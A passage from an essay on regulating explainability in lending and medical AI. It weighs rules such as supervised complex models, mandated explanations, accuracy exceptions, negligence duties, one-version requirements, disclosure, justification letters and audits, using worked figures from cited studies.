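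In a second test, the regulator cared only about how well the model would predict defaults in a downturn, while the lender gave a downturn 20% of the weight. Blattner and colleagues say that supervised complex models were better for both sides here too, but for the lender this is true only if the regulator chooses the simple model. Under the lender's weights, the error was about 0.130 with a supervised complex model, 0.142 with the regulator's simple model and 0.123 with the simple model the lender would choose itself. A lender that could choose its own simple model would therefore prefer a ban on complex models to supervision.

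The theory also assumes that the regulator knows the true pattern of repayment, and it ignores errors from limited data. Those errors are the main reason a simple model can be more accurate, so the theorem may not hold for a new lender with few past loans. A scorecard with more than five variables might also have narrowed the gap in the experiment.

The results are good evidence that a regulator can supervise a complex model without understanding all of it. They don't show that the lender can meet its duty to applicants in the same way. The summary goes to the regulator, and its five weights are chosen to reveal unequal treatment, so they wouldn't explain why an applicant was refused.

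### Requiring full explanations

A strict duty could also harm customers by changing how companies compete. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, imagine two firms that choose the quality and price of their products after a policymaker has set the amount of explanation. A customer's benefit from buying is

V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d

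V is the product's basic value to her, q is its quality, θ is how much she cares about quality, and p is the price. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). d is the distance between the firm's style of explanation and the one that suits her, and t is how much a poor fit bothers her.

With full explanations, the last term disappears and nobody has a reason to prefer one firm's explanations to the other's. If the products are also equally good, customers simply buy the cheaper one. In a market where firms compete mainly through their explanations, the model's assumptions give each firm a profit of

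t(1 − ξ)/2 − 1/(144β)

where β sets the cost of quality. If t and β are both 1, each firm earns about 0.043 when ξ is 0.9 and loses about 0.007 when ξ is 1. Firms that expect a loss leave the market, so customers get neither the product nor the explanation.

Mohammadi and colleagues warn against requiring full explanations, but they find that making explanations mandatory is usually better for society than letting firms opt out. They also find cases where a mandate adds nothing, because customers care mostly about quality and both firms would explain anyway.

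The model assumes that explanations cost nothing and have no effect on accuracy, so it can't show whether 100 extra errors are worth accepting. It also assumes that every customer buys from one of the firms, so it leaves out refused loan applicants, the people in lending who most need an explanation. It gives a reason to doubt that more explanation is always better for customers, but only a weak reason to tell refused applicants less.

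### Excusing more accurate systems

Another rule would let a lender keep a model it can't explain if the model is more accurate than the best explainable one by a set margin. US credit law has no such exception. The FDA does something similar under medical device law when it clears opaque software on evidence of its performance.

An exception rewards accuracy, but it also gives the lender a reason to build a bad scorecard to compare with System A. How well readable methods work varies so much between datasets that the lender could choose one that suits its data poorly and claim a large advantage for the ensemble. The regulator would need an independent team to build the scorecard and test both models on the same applicants.

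Even an honest comparison may not settle whether the lender qualifies. Systems A and B disagree about 600 applicants, and A is right about 350 of them. If these applicants are a random sample of the people who might apply, the 95% margin of error on the difference of 100 is about

1.96 × √(350 + 250) ≈ 48

System A's real advantage could therefore be between about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a regulator couldn't reliably apply a one-point threshold. To learn which refused applicants would have repaid, the lender would also have to lend to a random sample of the applicants the two systems disagree about and accept the resulting defaults.

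If System A qualifies for the exception, the lender makes fewer errors overall, but the 800 good payers it wrongly refuses have less chance of getting the mistake corrected. The exception wouldn't allow the lender to leave out the language model's reasons, because the model is more accurate when it gives them. It might allow a hospital to leave out a model's reasons, since most of the models tested on clinical text did worse when they reasoned first.

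### What negligence law might require

Courts may weigh accuracy against explanation even without a new rule. *Explainable AI under contract and tort law* (Hacker, Krestel and colleagues, 2020) argues this mainly from German and US law. A doctor who harms a patient by falling below the expected standard of care can be liable for negligence, and that could include choosing the wrong model.

On one account, a doctor must choose an explainable model if it performs as well as an opaque one. If it performs worse, she must weigh the lost accuracy against the mistakes that explanations would help her catch. Suppose an opaque model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 patients and doctors catch 5 of them, while an explainable model makes 70 and doctors catch 30. That leaves 45 uncaught mistakes with the opaque model and 40 with the explainable one, so the less accurate model is the better choice.

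Hacker and colleagues expect that catching mistakes will often require explanations. The later trials with clinicians make this doubtful, since heat maps did little to protect them from biased software. If doctors caught only 15 of the explainable model's 70 mistakes, 55 would remain and the opaque model would be the better choice.

They also say a doctor may sometimes use an opaque model but generally has no duty to. A duty arises only if a model consistently outperforms professionals, fits into clinical work and is affordable. They think fitting into clinical work usually requires explanations. They allow a possible exception for a model that is nearly perfect at a particular task, such as one that catches more than 95% of cases of a disease. A doctor who overrides a model for sound professional reasons would not be negligent, even if the model turned out to be right.

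To test whether explainable models are less accurate, researchers trained seven kinds of model to recognise spam among 5,574 text messages. A neural network was right 98.5% of the time, a simple method based on word counts 97.7% and a random forest 97.6%. Of the 1,839 test messages, the simple method classified about two more correctly than the random forest and about 15 fewer than the neural network. A few words are often enough to identify spam, so the differences could easily be larger in medicine.

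This approach would help patients more than borrowers. Doctors owe their patients a duty of care, but lenders generally have no duty to lend to strangers. A creditworthy applicant whom System B refuses would probably find it hard to sue for negligence, even if System A would have approved her.

### Testing, using and explaining the same version

Under a one-version rule, the lender would have to test, use and explain the same system, and measure its accuracy with the explanation switched on. Existing law already requires some of this, since lenders must explain the decision they actually made and medical device makers must retest significant changes. One logical option is to extend the requirement to every accuracy figure a lender reports.

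The rule lets the lender use either System A or System B. It affects the language model more. Without the rule, a lender could test the version that writes reasons, report its 87% accuracy, then switch the reasons off to save money. The system in use would then make ten more errors per 1,000 cases than the lender had reported, and would decide 60 of those cases differently from the version the regulator saw.

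A one-version rule, which requires the same version of a system to decide and explain, rewards developers whose systems are accurate while explaining themselves. It harms people who would have got the right decision only from a system that did not have to explain. But the rule makes clear that the version to test is the one that made the decision. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the test should include the officer, since explanations can change what officers do.

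As evidence, the regulator needs a record of the model, its full instructions and everything it wrote for each decision. It can then rerun a sample of cases and compare the results with the record. Language models sometimes give different answers to identical requests, so the regulator should first measure how often that happens. If identical runs disagree on 20 cases in 1,000, about 20 differences from the record would be expected, but 60 would suggest that the lender used a different version from the one it recorded.

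A lender could evade the rule by running the model several times and keeping the answer it prefers, so the record must include every run. It could also use a model that does its real reasoning in hidden text and then writes a short explanation for the applicant, so the rule would have to cover the hidden text too. Even then, the rule wouldn't guarantee that the stated reasons led to the decision, because a model can write reasons first and then decide without using them.

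This rule reduces accuracy only slightly and is compatible with any of the other rules that keep individual explanations. It is the natural minimum requirement for a system that decides differently when it must explain its decisions.

### Disclosing how many decisions change

Rules could also require a lender to report how many decisions change when its system must explain them. The report would be more useful if it counted corrected decisions and new errors separately, because an accuracy figure alone gives only the net effect.

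However, a rule that judged lenders by the number of decisions they changed would reward them for leaving decisions alone, even if their explanations were worse. A lender that kept System A and added a poor after-the-fact explanation would report zero changes, while one that switched to System B and gave the correct reasons would report 600.

The number of differing decisions a lender reports also depends on what it compares its system with. A lender that has always used a scorecard has no system that decides without having to explain, so it could truthfully report zero. Another could choose a comparison model that agrees with its scorecard. To prevent this, the regulator would have to specify the comparison and run both systems on the same cases. It could not do so for models whose reasoning nobody can switch off.

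Disclosure moves errors from one group to another only if someone acts on it. The lender could, for example, send the 600 disputed applications to loan officers. Both System A and System B misjudge 850 other applicants. If officers decided 70% of the disputed cases correctly, they would get 180 wrong, for a total of 1,030 errors, fewer than with either system. Officers would have to be right more than 58% of the time to improve on System A. These may be difficult cases, so the lender should test its officers before relying on them.

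### Asking for a justification

Górski argues that people refused credit need a justification for the outcome more than an account of how it was computed. Similarly, a judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, but doesn't have to describe what happened in her brain. A Polish judge who relies on an expert can't just say that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score shouldn't be able to just say that the score decided.

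The justification would give the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and the reasoning that leads to a refusal. Górski bases this on a broad reading of the EU's consumer credit directive, which entitles applicants to an explanation of the logic, significance and effects of automated processing. He also cites earlier research in which lawyers saw which passages of a text had most influenced a model but were unsure how to interpret them.

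This rule rewards lenders for having a clear lending policy and following it. It can also change decisions, because a lender that can't justify a refusal under its policy presumably has to approve the loan. Suppose the lender can't justify 100 of System A's 1,500 refusals. If 40 of those applicants would default, approving all 100 removes 60 wrong refusals and adds 40 wrong approvals, so accuracy rises. If 60 would default, accuracy falls.

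The main weakness is that a good argument for a refusal may omit the factors that led to the model's decision. System A might turn someone down largely because of where she lives, while the letter cites her debts. Even if the debts and the policy on debt are real, the letter would break US law and probably fall short of the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It would also harm the applicant by leading her to challenge the wrong reason.

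Górski says language models can write "seemingly convincing" justifications but can also present false information as fact, and therefore proposes adding logical rules written by experts. Such rules could catch a false statement about an applicant's debts, but not necessarily a true statement that played no part in the decision.

A regulator could ask the same system to justify approving the applicant. If the argument for approval is just as good as the argument for refusal, the latter does little to explain the decision. The regulator could also check whether the lender approved other people with similar debts. Górski's proposal would be useful as an addition to the real reasons, since it tells applicants why the lender thinks those reasons are good, but it would let lenders hide the real reasons if it replaced them.

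### Replacing individual explanations with audits

If audits replaced individual explanations, as Karlan and Kugelberg's argument suggests they sometimes could, the lender could keep System A and avoid the 100 extra errors. This rule would reward good results across all applicants, but it would be worse for people with mistakes in their files. An auditor might estimate from a sample that wrong data caused 45 of the 1,500 refusals, but most of those 45 people would never find out.

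Auditors would need access to the model, its data and the outcomes of past loans. The AI Act already allows authorities to see a system's source code in some circumstances, but this supplements people's rights to an explanation. Blattner and colleagues note that waiting for loan outcomes makes an audit slow. It is also hard to tell a bad model from bad luck, and a lender that fears being fined for bad luck may lend too cautiously.

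Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, show how audits can encourage a firm to make its system harder to understand. In their model, the firm tries to minimise

C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

Here x is how explainable the system is, and C is the cost of changing x, including any lost accuracy. The system obeys the law with probability p, and Ψ is the cost of achieving that probability. The rest is the expected fine. The regulator audits with probability m, an audit detects a violation with probability η, and the fine is F.

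Explainability makes it cheaper for a firm to find and fix its own violations, but it can also help an auditor find them. Suppose the chance of an audit is 50% and the fine is $10 million.

| | Opaque system | Explainable system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that an audit detects it | 20% | 80% |
| Expected fine | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The opaque system breaks the law twice as often, but its expected fine is half as large. If audits detected 60% of violations in both systems, the expected fine would be $300,000 for the opaque system and $150,000 for the explainable one, so the firm would have a reason to invest in explainability. Lambin and Raizonville prove more generally that audits always encourage explainability when it doesn't help auditors, but that firms obscure their systems when explainability helps auditors a lot and saves the firm little.

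These results are for "technology-neutral" audits, in which the regulator audits every firm equally often because it can't see beforehand how explainable each system is. Lambin and Raizonville then suppose that firms must disclose how explainable their systems are. The regulator may audit firms with explainable systems less because it trusts them, which encourages explainability, or more because their violations are easier to find, which discourages it. Where audits backfire, Lambin and Raizonville suggest considering a minimum standard of explainability or no audits. They add that firms would have a much stronger incentive to make their systems explainable if they had to prove that they had obeyed the law.

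The model is not based on data, and it assumes that auditors never accuse an innocent firm. It covers harms such as discrimination, not ordinary mistakes about who will repay, and it includes no applicants who can ask for reasons. Still, it suggests a problem with relying on audits alone. A lender that owes every refused applicant an explanation has a reason to understand its own system. Replacing that duty with audits would remove the reason just when the lender might start to benefit from opacity.

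A lender could show auditors a version of its system that behaves better than the one it uses, so audits work only if lenders must use the same version for audits and real decisions. The language model's owner could also save money by no longer having the model give reasons, but this would make its decisions somewhat less accurate.

### Drafting rules that are hard to evade

*Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, by Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, describes a ten-week experiment in writing rules on explainability. A sociology student drafted a new policy each week for seven weeks, and a computer science student tried to comply with it. Academics and doctoral students advised them. The computer science student often looked for loopholes by building an obviously bad model or explanation that satisfied the policy's wording.

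One of her models predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from unbalanced data. According to its explanation, the model relied heavily on age for people over 50 but very little for anyone younger. The policy team could tell something was wrong, and their questions helped reveal the bias. In general, both sides could recognise a bad explanation before they could agree on what made a good one.

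Some requirements looked precise but didn't work. One draft required the system's "confidence", but the engineers didn't know whether this meant confidence in the prediction, in the explanation or something else. Another limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type, which was too short to explain anything properly. Later drafts instead stated who the explanation was for and what it should help them do.

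The teams also changed their minds about evidence. At first they relied on things that are easy to document, such as accuracy figures and Shapley values. In the sixth week they realised that none of these shows whether people understand an explanation, and that a developer would have to test it on users to find out. But the policy drafted in week seven didn't require developers to show that their explanations worked.

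Nahar and colleagues don't recommend any one of their drafts, and two students working with public datasets are a poor substitute for a regulator facing companies with money at stake. But asking an engineer to get round a rule is an easy way to test it before it takes effect. An engineer testing a disclosure rule, for example, would soon notice that a lender can report that no decisions changed if it never builds a second system.
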